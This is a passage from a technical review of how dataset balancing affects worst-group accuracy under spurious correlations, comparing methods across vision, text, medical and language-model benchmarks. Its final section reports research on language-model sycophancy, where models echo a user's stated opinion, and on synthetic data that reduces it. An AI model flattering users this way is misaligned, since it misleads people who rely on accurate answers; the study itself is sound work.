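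Worst-class accuracy, however, can hide poor performance on a small group within a class. In CelebA, only about 6% of blond people are men. A model that recognises 90% of the blond women and 50% of the blond men has an accuracy of about 88% on the blond class, so its poor performance on the men barely affects the score. The criterion mostly helps by improving accuracy on the rare class, much as class balancing does.

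On Waterbirds, the criterion works better than it would on a natural sample because the validation set is balanced within each class. Accuracies of 90% and 50% on the two waterbird groups give a class accuracy of 70%, compared with 88% under the training set's 95-to-5 mix.

### Search budgets, seeds and error bars

Giving every method the same number of runs favours methods with fewer hyperparameters. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, ERM had 105 possible settings on the image datasets, not counting the stopping point, while JTT, which has two extra hyperparameters, had 1,890. Fifty random draws can cover almost half of ERM's settings but less than 3% of JTT's.

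The search also left out a weight of 1 on the misclassified examples, the setting at which JTT is the same as ERM. Because of that setting, Liu and colleagues expected JTT to do at least as well as ERM, given enough validation data. The lowest weight in the search was 4, which may partly explain why JTT finished behind ERM on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues also fixed group DRO's step size at 0.1 instead of tuning it.

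Delzer and Bender tuned the methods less evenly. They ran extensive searches for two methods based on explanations of the network's decisions and tried five values of weight decay for group DRO, but used only one learning rate and no regularisation for last-layer retraining. To give all methods the same data, they also had to retrain the last layer on images that the network had already fitted, and they acknowledged that this probably made last-layer retraining less effective.

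Many of the leads in recent papers could be due to chance, because they are no larger than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SCER scored 74.0 ± 1.0, compared with 73.7 ± 0.3 for LISA, a method that blends pairs of training examples, and 73.3 ± 0.5 for a plain resampling baseline. On MultiNLI, SCER scored 76.8 ± 0.5 and group DRO scored 76.0 ± 0.7. The SCER paper presents its method as the best on both datasets, but these differences are too small to establish that.

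*SAGE* reports a lead of 0.8 points on Waterbirds over the best earlier method that uses no group labels. If the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, each with 642 test images, that is a difference of five images.

Error bars also usually leave out the sampling error that comes from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of about 2.7 points, no matter how many times the training is repeated. Some of this error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but the rest makes it less certain that a small lead would hold on new photographs.

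### Which CivilComments, and which Waterbirds?

Liu and colleagues scored CivilComments on 16 overlapping groups, two for each identity, whereas the coarse version has four groups. Pooling the identities can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the toxic comments about one identity and 80% of those about each of the other seven, and the eight sets are the same size and don't overlap. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% when the identities are separate, but it scores 77.5% on the pooled group.

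The choice of version changes some methods' scores more than others. Kirichenko and colleagues used separate identities and reported 55.6% for ERM and 70.1% for DFR. Izmailov and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the coarse version and reported 61.0% and 78.8%. ERM was about 5 points higher on the coarse version and DFR almost 9, so a table that mixes the two versions can exaggerate a method's gain over ERM.

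At least one recent table seems to mix scores from the 16-group and coarse versions of the dataset. Ye and colleagues list ERM at 57.4% and JTT at 69.3%, which are the 2021 scores on 16 groups. In the same column they list DFR at 81.8%, a figure from LaBonte and colleagues that looks like a coarse-version score. Ye and colleagues report 80.2% for their own method.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% for its method on CivilComments, about 10 points more than for group DRO and DFR. This might be a real gain, since the paper describes the dataset as having eight identities. But scores near 80% are ordinary on the coarse version of the dataset, so it would help to know exactly which groups were scored.

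Waterbirds has a different problem, which arises when a method also trains on the validation set. The dataset's makers had a good reason to balance that set. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, but with the training set's skew it would contain about 14, and choosing a model by its accuracy on 14 images would be close to guesswork.

Both of these 2025 methods do so. Ye and colleagues fit their last layer to half of the validation set, and Li and colleagues learn a transformation of the features from it. Neither uses group labels for this. But Ye and colleagues draw the two classes equally from the validation set, and on Waterbirds this also makes the four groups equal in size. Their method therefore gets the same balanced data there as DFR, without using group labels.

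CelebA's validation set doesn't help in this way, since only 182 of its 19,867 images show blond men. The scores fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, the two methods reached 92.2% and 91.1%, close to DFR's 92.9%. On CelebA they reached 84.4% and 84.3%, about 4 points behind DFR's 88.3%. CelebA could be harder for them for other reasons, but if a method trains on the validation data, its Waterbirds score is weak evidence that it works without group labels.

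### Do recent papers still use the old baselines?

All four of the recent papers compared here reuse old scores, and none of their main tables includes group subsampling.

| Paper | ERM on CelebA | JTT on CelebA | Group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (2025) | 47.2, the 2021 score | 81.1, the 2021 score | no |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 47.2, the 2021 score | 81.1, the 2021 score | no |
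| SCER (2025) | 62.6, from Yang and colleagues | not in the main tables | no, but has a resampling baseline |
| *SAGE* (2026) | 44.6, new run | 81.1, the 2021 score | no |

The low ERM scores make the new methods look very effective. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 20 points, from 61.2% to 82.0%. The improvement would be 8.5 points if they had compared against the tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues.

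That comparison would be unfair in the other direction, though. The tuned ERM used group labels for selection, while the methods in *SAGE* and the papers by Li and Ye use none. When Idrissi and colleagues selected ERM by average accuracy, it scored 57.9%, lower than the old baseline, so 61% is a reasonable figure for ordinary ERM when the method being compared uses no group labels. The missing baseline is ERM selected by worst-class accuracy, the criterion Ye and colleagues used for their own method. The omission of group subsampling is harder to justify for SCER, because it trains with group labels.

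The papers also differ on which methods use group labels. Ye and colleagues and *SAGE* correctly mark JTT as needing them for validation. Li and colleagues mark it as needing none, although the JTT scores they report depended on those labels. This mistake hurts their own method in the comparison because it hides JTT's extra supervision.

Combining copied scores with new ones makes the gains hard to interpret. Ye et al. and Li et al. both list JTT at 60.4% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. But one paper lists ERM at 22.0% and the other at 31.2%, so JTT's apparent gain is either 38 or 29 points.

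Rerunning a baseline isn't always better than copying its published result. *SAGE* lists DFR at 88.3% on CelebA in its main comparison, copied from the original paper. A later experiment in *SAGE* reruns DFR without its ℓ1 penalty or its averaging over ten subsets, and gets 62.8%. The experiment was meant to compare real validation images with generated ones, which reached 82.6% under the same settings. Applying the same simplifications to both is a fair way to isolate the effect of the data. But it doesn't show that generated images beat the full DFR method, and the copied 88.3% suggests that they don't.

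### What if the validation set has only a few minority examples?

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender argued that earlier papers, including those that introduced group DRO and JTT, had made tuning artificially easy. Those papers' validation sets contained plenty of minority examples, either because someone had curated them or because the datasets were very large. Medical datasets are often neither curated in this way nor that large.

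To imitate that situation, Delzer and Bender used 800 training images and 200 validation images for most of their tests. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. They selected models by average group accuracy, the plain mean of the accuracies on the four groups. A single mistake in a two-image group lowers this score by 12.5 percentage points.

For example, in the version of the Camelyon17 tissue images with two minority groups, the uncorrected network's average group accuracy was 75.0% on the validation data and 55.3% on the test data. Each minority group had only two validation images. Judging from the reported figures, the network classified both correctly in one group and both incorrectly in the other.

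This makes model selection unreliable. Suppose one model is right on 60% of a minority group and another on 40%. With two validation images, the better model scores higher only 48% of the time. They tie 35% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 18% of the time. With 133 images, as in Waterbirds, the better model would almost always score higher.

Delzer and Bender repeated several tests with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts the network relied on. In a test on smiling faces, where a watermark was the spurious attribute, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group, but only 20% of them belonged there. Even so, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher with these labels (40.8%) than with the correct ones (4.8%).

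On a simpler dataset of coloured squares, SpRAy mislabelled about three images in 1,000. The worst-group accuracy of one explanation-based method still changed from 53.6% to 75.2%.

Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely cause and call selection under these conditions "inherently unreliable". They report one score per method and dataset, without a spread over repeated runs, so chance in training could also have contributed. Repeating the training with a fixed stopping point would separate the two explanations.

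Their comparison also shows how hard it is to keep supervision equal. One of their methods, CFKD, generates altered images, and a teacher labels whether the true class has changed. CFKD needs no group labels, which is an advantage when they are scarce. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a second network trained on data with equal groups. Delzer and Bender justify this network as a substitute for a human expert, but it still gave CFKD information that group DRO and last-layer retraining did not receive.

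### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair comparison would use the same pretrained network, dataset version and split for every method. It would also separate methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation or not at all. ERM and class upsampling should appear in all three categories, tuned by whatever criterion each category allows. Group subsampling should appear wherever group labels are available for the training data. If one method trains on validation data, the baselines should be allowed to as well.

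Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, and its search should include the settings that reduce it to ERM. Reporting how the best score grows with the number of settings tried would be even more informative, because someone with time for five runs may need a different method from someone with time for fifty. Papers should also report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues came close to this standard, but their results leave out average accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of it was lost when ERM reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

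Detecting a smaller difference between methods takes more repeated runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method. Idrissi and colleagues used five, Ye and colleagues used three, and *SAGE* also used three.

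## When does balancing fail, and would the benchmarks show it?

Balancing fails when a group has few or no training examples, when the labels for the spurious attribute are missing or wrong, and when other misleading cues remain in the data. It can also do harm when the attribute actually affects the label. The four standard benchmarks show little of this, because researchers use each one to test a single known cue, and every group has at least some examples.

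### Results for four kinds of shift

The broadest comparison is SubpopBench, the test suite of 20 algorithms and 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues built for *Change is Hard*. They distinguish four ways in which training data can differ from test data:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with the class in training but not in testing.
- In attribute imbalance, some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
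- In class imbalance, some classes are much rarer than others.
- In attribute generalisation, the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

The researchers classify half of the datasets as combining several kinds. The other six have only one, so they show most clearly where balancing helps. The table shows worst-group accuracy on these six when every method could use whatever group labels exist. Here, resampling means upsampling and reweighting means upweighting.

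| Kind of shift | Dataset | ERM | Resampling | Reweighting | Best of 19 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Class imbalance | MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 18.7 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 73.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.8 | 72.3 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Attribute imbalance | MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
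| Attribute generalisation | ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Attribute generalisation | Living17 (new kinds of animal) | 8.7 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

Resampling ranked second or third on all six datasets, counting ties. Reweighting ranked joint second on MetaShift and third on MIMIC-CXR, but seventh on MIMICNotes and twelfth on MultiNLI. The scores behind these rankings are all optimistic because, for this setting, the researchers selected models by test-set accuracy.

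Balancing helped most under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance it helped by 2 to 6 points, and group DRO did better on both datasets. Under attribute generalisation it helped very little. Reweighting and ERM have identical scores on ImageNetBG and Living17 because neither dataset has attribute labels and the classes are equal in size, so every weight equals one.

The gains under attribute imbalance depend on group labels. Without them, the methods can balance only the classes. Resampling's lead over ERM then shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.4 on MultiNLI, and on MIMIC-CXR it goes from 3.0 points ahead of ERM to 1.1 behind. Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods barely help with attribute imbalance. Their conclusion is fair when group labels are missing, but it seems too pessimistic about group DRO when they are available, since group DRO then beat ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI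 and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR.

A further experiment tested balancing separately for the last layer and for feature learning. Balancing the data for the last layer alone added 8.1 points on average under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation. Balancing during feature learning added 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and nothing under the other three kinds of shift. So the finding that a better last layer is usually enough holds for only two of the four kinds of shift.

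In the overall ranking with group labels, reweighting comes first with an average of 70.8%, ahead of group DRO at 69.6%, but these averages mix different measures. For MIMICNotes, the summary table lists ERM at 83.1%, while the dataset's own table gives ERM's worst-group accuracy as 18.7%. The columns for two other datasets have the same problem. When the worst-group accuracies from the individual tables are averaged instead, plain reweighting (63.5%) is still about level with the best method, group DRO (63.9%), and ERM averages 50.8%.

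### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy does not directly measure precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any class.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → reweighting | Worst-case precision, ERM → reweighting |
|---|---|---|
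| CheXpert | 50.2 → 75.7 | 37.6 → 28.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.7 | 76.4 → 63.2 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 → 72.5 | 57.8 → 50.8 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 86.9 | 60.7 → 77.5 |

The loss follows from the size of the classes. If a rare class makes up a share *π* of the test data, and the model is right on a fraction *r* of that class and a fraction *s* of the other, its precision on the rare class is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

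In CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, the rare class is "no finding", which makes up about 10% of the images. A model that is right on 79% of each class has a precision of 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.189), or 29%, on this class, close to the figure in the table. So most of the patients the reweighted model declared clear were not. ERM's precision was also low, at 38%, but ERM is still the better choice for a hospital that wants to send healthy patients home, even though the reweighted model has higher worst-group accuracy.

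Waterbirds is an exception, as both measures improved. ERM's reliance on the background also lowers its precision a lot there, because the test set is balanced across backgrounds. Tests on Waterbirds alone would not have revealed the trade-off.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that benchmarks often rank methods in different orders, although the orders should be similar if the benchmarks measure the same ability. In the published SubpopBench scores, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or dim light. Across all methods, scores on the two datasets are negatively correlated.

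This example is weaker evidence than it seems. NICO++ has up to 360 groups with about 50 test images each, so the lowest group accuracy is a noisy measure. Some methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run, which is impossible with 50 images, so some of the worst groups must be even smaller. DFR also had to refit a last layer for 60 classes on only about 145 validation images per class, and its average accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for ERM. Too little data for the last layer could explain DFR's low rank even if spurious cues played no part. But Waterbirds and CelebA also agree only mildly, and Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in WILDS, a separate collection of benchmarks.

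They propose three tests for a benchmark:

1. ERM failure: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

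To decide which problems are similar, they define a statistic that measures how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}$$

Here *X* and *Y* are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. *M*<sub>ERM</sub> is a network trained by ERM, and *M*<sub>RW</sub> is the same network trained with group upweighting. *K* is positive if the reweighted network gives the correct labels a higher probability than the ERM network does. Simpler measures, such as how often the attribute and the class occur together, don't account for whether a network can easily detect the attribute in the image.

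*K* changed as expected when the researchers altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the spurious correlation or added noise to the bird, and fell when they added noise to the background. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave nearly the same values of *K* (a correlation of 0.97).

The convergent validity test then plots a benchmark's agreement with each of the others against their difference in *K*. Agreement should decline as the difference grows, and the score is how steeply it declines.

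| Benchmark | *K* | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | class-balanced loss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | reweighting |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | group DRO |
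| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | group DRO |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | resampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | last-layer retraining |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | group DRO |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. The other seven pass, although the researchers give no exact cut-offs, and MetaShift's pass looks marginal. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47 but no published score for convergent validity, so its status is unclear. MultiNLI's failure matters here because MultiNLI is the one standard benchmark where group DRO clearly beat balancing. Bell and colleagues blame the failure on using MultiNLI for a purpose its makers never intended, not on the dataset itself. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, despite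 its high validity scores, because its binary gender labels could harm people who don't fit them.

Simple balancing does well on the valid benchmarks. Reweighting is the best method on Citybirds, resampling is best on MetaShift, and a class-balanced loss, which is a form of reweighting, is best on CheXpert. Group DRO has the highest average over all benchmarks, but resampling has the highest over the valid ones. In a comparison on nine datasets, resampling beat group DRO on six, though its average advantage over all nine was only 0.7 points.

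They also suggest that practitioners calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This choice gave the best result on five of eight datasets, counting one tie, mostly by small margins. This approach requires group labels, so practitioners can't use it if they don't know the spurious attribute.

### Are the benchmarks built to suit balancing?

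Balancing needs a known attribute with correct labels and at least a few examples in every group. The standard benchmarks provide all of these, and in Waterbirds the attribute is also unusually strongly linked to the class. Yang and colleagues measured this link on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). Waterbirds scores 0.67, and no other dataset in their collection scores above 0.13. They don't list MultiNLI or CivilComments as cases of spurious correlation.

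Bell and colleagues built two datasets that show unequal groups alone do not create the problem. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. All three datasets have the same group sizes as one another, but *K* is 1.32 for both bird datasets and only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not tell the continents apart, so the network had no easy shortcut for balancing to remove.

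*K* measures a problem by how much reweighting helps, so a dataset with a serious spurious cue that reweighting can't fix would have a low *K* and look like a dataset with no spurious cue. The version of *K* that uses group DRO has the same limitation because it relies on the same group labels.

Balancing's success therefore comes partly from the choice of tasks. Resampling and reweighting also did well on real X-rays and online comments, so artificial images don't fully explain it. But every benchmark that passes the tests has a known, labelled attribute, and the problems below arise mostly when the attribute is unknown or unlabelled.

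### Groups with few examples or none

In their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested much smaller groups. In eight of their nine tests, the attribute matched the class in 98% of the images from at least one class, and each minority group had eight training images, which left DFR with only 32 images for training the last layer. They did not test plain group subsampling or reweighting.

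It did include three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that encodes the attribute and removes it. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network for sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates altered images and has a teacher label them. The table gives each method's average published score over the nine tests, using the correct group labels.

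| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests. Most of its images fall in the rare groups, so it effectively balances the data by adding examples instead of discarding them. But in one of the two tests on tissue images, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while DFR raised it to 60.5%.

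The ranking probably makes balancing look weaker than it is, partly because CFKD's teacher gave it an advantage and reusing training images hurt DFR. The researchers also trained every network from scratch on about 800 to 1,200 images, and DFR did badly on Waterbirds without pretraining too. A pretrained network's features might have been good enough for 32 images to be useful. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

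The ninth test used microscope images of ovarian follicles, with follicle size as a natural spurious attribute. The smallest group had 93 training images, so DFR could use 372. DFR reached an average group accuracy of 82.7%, just behind CFKD's 83.9%, and had the highest worst-group accuracy, although the rarest group has only about a dozen test images. This result and the one on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, suggest that several dozen examples in the smallest group can be enough and eight usually aren't, though the threshold must depend on the task and the features.

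If a group is empty, upweighting would have to divide by zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Suppose Waterbirds had no images of waterbirds on land. The only way to make class and background independent by discarding images would be to drop every image with a land background. Balancing the classes would then leave 184 landbirds and 184 waterbirds, all on water. A model trained on these images would have to generalise to a new background, a setting where SubpopBench found no benefit from balancing.

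CFKD can still work when a group is missing because it can generate images for that group. This requires an image generator that can produce convincing examples of a group absent from its training data, and a teacher who can label them correctly.

### Missing or incorrect attribute labels

In SubpopBench, reweighting became less accurate on the worst group when group labels were missing. With group labels for all the data, its worst-group accuracy was 89.7% on CelebA and 86.9% on Waterbirds. With labels only for validation, it had to balance classes instead, and accuracy fell to 81.5% and 72.5%. With no group labels, it was 69.6% and 71.9%. Nearly all of the loss on Waterbirds came from training without the labels, while more than half of the loss on CelebA came from selecting a model without them. Class balancing is a closer substitute for group balancing on CelebA because its attribute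 is less tightly linked to the class.

Even rare labelling errors can do surprising damage. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds are wrong, the apparent group of waterbirds on land has about 106 images, but only 53 of them show land. The other 53 are mislabelled waterbirds on water, a group 19 times as large as the true group of waterbirds on land. The same happens to landbirds on water.

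After subsampling makes the four apparent groups equal in size, only a quarter of the waterbirds are really on land, and only a quarter of the landbirds are really on water. Predicting the bird from the background alone is therefore still right 75% of the time, compared with 50% after correct balancing. Even with a 1% error rate, it is right 58% of the time.

Delzer and Bender encountered both problems when they replaced the correct group labels with those from SpRAy, the image-clustering tool. On four of the nine datasets, SpRAy produced no usable groups. On the other five, DFR raised average group accuracy by 5.9 points with the correct labels and by 2.0 points with SpRAy's, about a third as much.

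One answer is to infer groups from a model's mistakes, and some methods that do this worked well on the standard benchmarks. However, they depend on the relevant cue showing up in the model's errors. If it doesn't, the benchmarks can't expose the problem either, because they calculate worst-group accuracy only for labelled groups. *K* also became less reliable when Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some attribute labels.

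### Several cues at once

Real images can contain several misleading cues. Yang and colleagues extend their formula to this case by giving each attribute *a*<sub>*i*</sub> its own factor:

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} = \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a_i \mid x_{\text{core}})}$$

This assumes the attributes are independent of one another, both overall and within each class. Balancing one attribute then sets its factor to one and leaves the others unchanged.

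If the cues are related, balancing one can strengthen another. Suppose that in Waterbirds the weather also matched the class, in 60% of the images with the usual background and 90% of those with the unusual one. It would match in 61.5% of the full dataset, because few images have the unusual background. Group balancing gives both kinds of background equal weight, which would raise the match to 75% and make the weather a much better shortcut.

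A network can also switch to a second cue that hasn't become any stronger in the data, because the easiest shortcut no longer works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a 2022 paper by Li and colleagues (not the team behind *Let Samples Speak*) in which reducing reliance on one attribute increased reliance on another. SubpopBench evaluates only one attribute at a time, so it can't detect this effect.

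Balancing all the cues together quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Two classes and *m* attributes with two values each make 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> groups. CelebA has 40 annotated attributes, so predicting hair colour while balancing the other 39 would mean dividing 162,770 photographs among about 1.1 trillion groups, nearly all of them empty. A practitioner therefore has to choose a few attributes to balance, and can choose the wrong ones.

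### Cues that survive balancing

In text, a cue may be a combination of words. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of reviews with "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", where "good" and "not bad" mark positive reviews and the other two mark negative ones. Each word then occurs equally often in both classes, but a model can still predict every label from the combinations.

That is desirable in this example because the pairs carry the meaning. Other pairs might match the label only by accident, and one can't tell the two cases apart from the word counts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, too many to check by hand. Balancing every pair would also make "not good" equally common in positive and negative reviews, which would remove the information needed to classify them.

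Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words leaves correlations that more powerful models can exploit, and that removing every correlation would also remove common sense and knowledge of the world. This is a strong argument against balancing as a complete solution, but a weaker one against balancing a single attribute whose correlation with the label is known to cause harm, such as the identities mentioned in CivilComments, where the aim is only to remove that correlation.

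### When the attribute really affects the label

Waterbirds is close to an ideal case for balancing because its makers chose the background behind each bird, and the background has no effect on the species. Making the groups equal in size removes only the correlation that their choice created.

The result is different when the attribute helps to cause the label. Suppose age affects the risk of a disease, half the patients are old, and half of each age group have a certain symptom. The table uses invented risks to show what a model would learn from the original data and from the same data after group balancing by age and disease.

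| Patient | Actual risk | Risk in the balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with the symptom | 80% | 73% |
| Old, without it | 40% | 31% |
| Young, with the symptom | 40% | 67% |
| Young, without it | 10% | 25% |

Balancing makes the disease equally common in both age groups, as intended. But a classifier trained on the balanced data to predict the more likely outcome would diagnose the disease in every young patient who has the symptom, although 60% of these patients are healthy.

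Balancing also creates a link between age and the symptom. In the original data, 50% of each age group has the symptom, but in the balanced data, 60% of young patients and 46% of old patients have it, because balancing gives extra weight to young patients who are ill. A penalty added to make predictions independent of age would then discourage the model from using the symptom.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff et al., 2024) shows that balancing often doesn't remove just the unwanted link from a task's causal structure, and that it can interfere with other corrections such as regularisation. Worst-group accuracy might not reveal these failures, because it weights every group equally, however common that group is among real patients.

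### When equal groups are not the best mix

Even with one correctly labelled attribute, equal groups don't always give the highest worst-group accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier learns a threshold on one feature to separate two groups, one from each class. The feature is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and on +1 with a standard deviation of 2 in the second.

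With equal weights, total error is lowest with the threshold at 0.24, where the error rates are 11% for the narrow group and 35% for the wide one. Giving the wide group twice the weight moves the threshold to −0.33, where both error rates are 25%. The total error is slightly higher, but the worst group's error rate falls by 10 points. This may matter in practice, because LaBonte and colleagues usually found more spread in the smaller group of a class.

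For real networks, Hill and colleagues note, citing Qiao and colleagues (2025), that equal groups may not give the best possible worst-group accuracy in last-layer retraining but are often close. That agrees with the calculations by Pan and colleagues, in which many uneven mixes did nearly as well as equal ones. The largest known exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO's changing weights clearly helped. On other datasets, a better ratio would gain only a few points and may be hard to find, because the search needs enough validation examples in every group to measure such small differences.

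## Does balancing also work for language models, image-text models and reinforcement learning agents?

Balancing probably works in these settings too, but few studies test it directly. The studies described here on language models and image-text models show that changing the training data can weaken a misleading cue, but they don't compare this with a method like group DRO. Reinforcement learning has one such comparison, in which the more elaborate method usually did better when informative examples were very rare. None of these studies has the full design of the benchmark experiments, which compare training on equal-sized groups with a specialised method and measure worst-group accuracy.

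### Post-training with more or fewer misleading examples

After learning from large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through post-training, which teaches it to give useful answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
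- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers, each marked as good or bad.

They built nine training sets and put a misleading pattern into either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, the good answers in those examples contained a date and the bad ones didn't. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on every version, for a total of 162 models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sizes, with the 10% version first and the 90% version second.

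| Task | Misleading pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | every good answer is "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.7 / 20.0 | 30.9 / 28.4 |
| | answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.2 / 29.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 |
| | good answers contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 30.4 / 31.7 | 31.1 / 30.2 |
| | good answers contain a certain word | 46.6 / 46.9 | 31.1 / 30.6 | 30.5 / 30.7 |
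| Arithmetic | good answers contain certain words | 55.1 / 56.7 | 80.2 / 80.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 |
| | all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 80.0 / 75.1 | 78.7 / 77.9 |
| Following instructions | good answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 / 32.9 | 38.4 / 39.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 |

On the two remaining instruction tasks, average accuracy never exceeded 14% and was often zero.

Lowering the share of misleading examples clearly helped in the first two rows, mostly under SFT. On arithmetic with restricted answers, it helped KTO by 5 points but hurt SFT by 10. When the pattern was a date or a certain word, the cases most like the background in Waterbirds, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points.

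The models may still have followed those patterns. A language model can add a needless date to an answer and still be right, whereas a classifier that follows a misleading cue gives the wrong class. Overall accuracy can also hide failures on a small group. The "no answer" set is a different problem, closer to extreme class imbalance, because it mostly teaches the model not to answer.

KTO and DPO may look stable only because they changed the models less. SFT ran for three epochs, while the other two ran for one epoch with a learning rate at most a quarter as high. The comparison leaves out the original models' accuracy, which would help to check this. It also has no 50% version and no robust training method, so it shows only that the composition of the data sometimes matters.

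### Making a user's opinion uninformative

Language models often agree with whatever view a user expresses, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The user's opinion works like a spurious attribute. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wrote new training data in which the user's opinion was not linked to the correct answer.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false statements, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. It then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, regardless of whether it was true. This method has the same aim as group balancing, but adds examples instead of discarding them.

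The researchers also had to filter the training data by removing claims that each model got wrong when it saw them without the user's opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to guess. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training, but with it the model was almost always right. As with last-layer retraining, removing a misleading cue helps only if the model can already recognise the core feature.

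Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on new data. On questions of opinion, such as politics, the models then matched the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often than they had before fine-tuning. This is a partial fix, since in the smallest model the new data lowered the rate by 8.8 points after earlier instruction training had raised it by 26.0.

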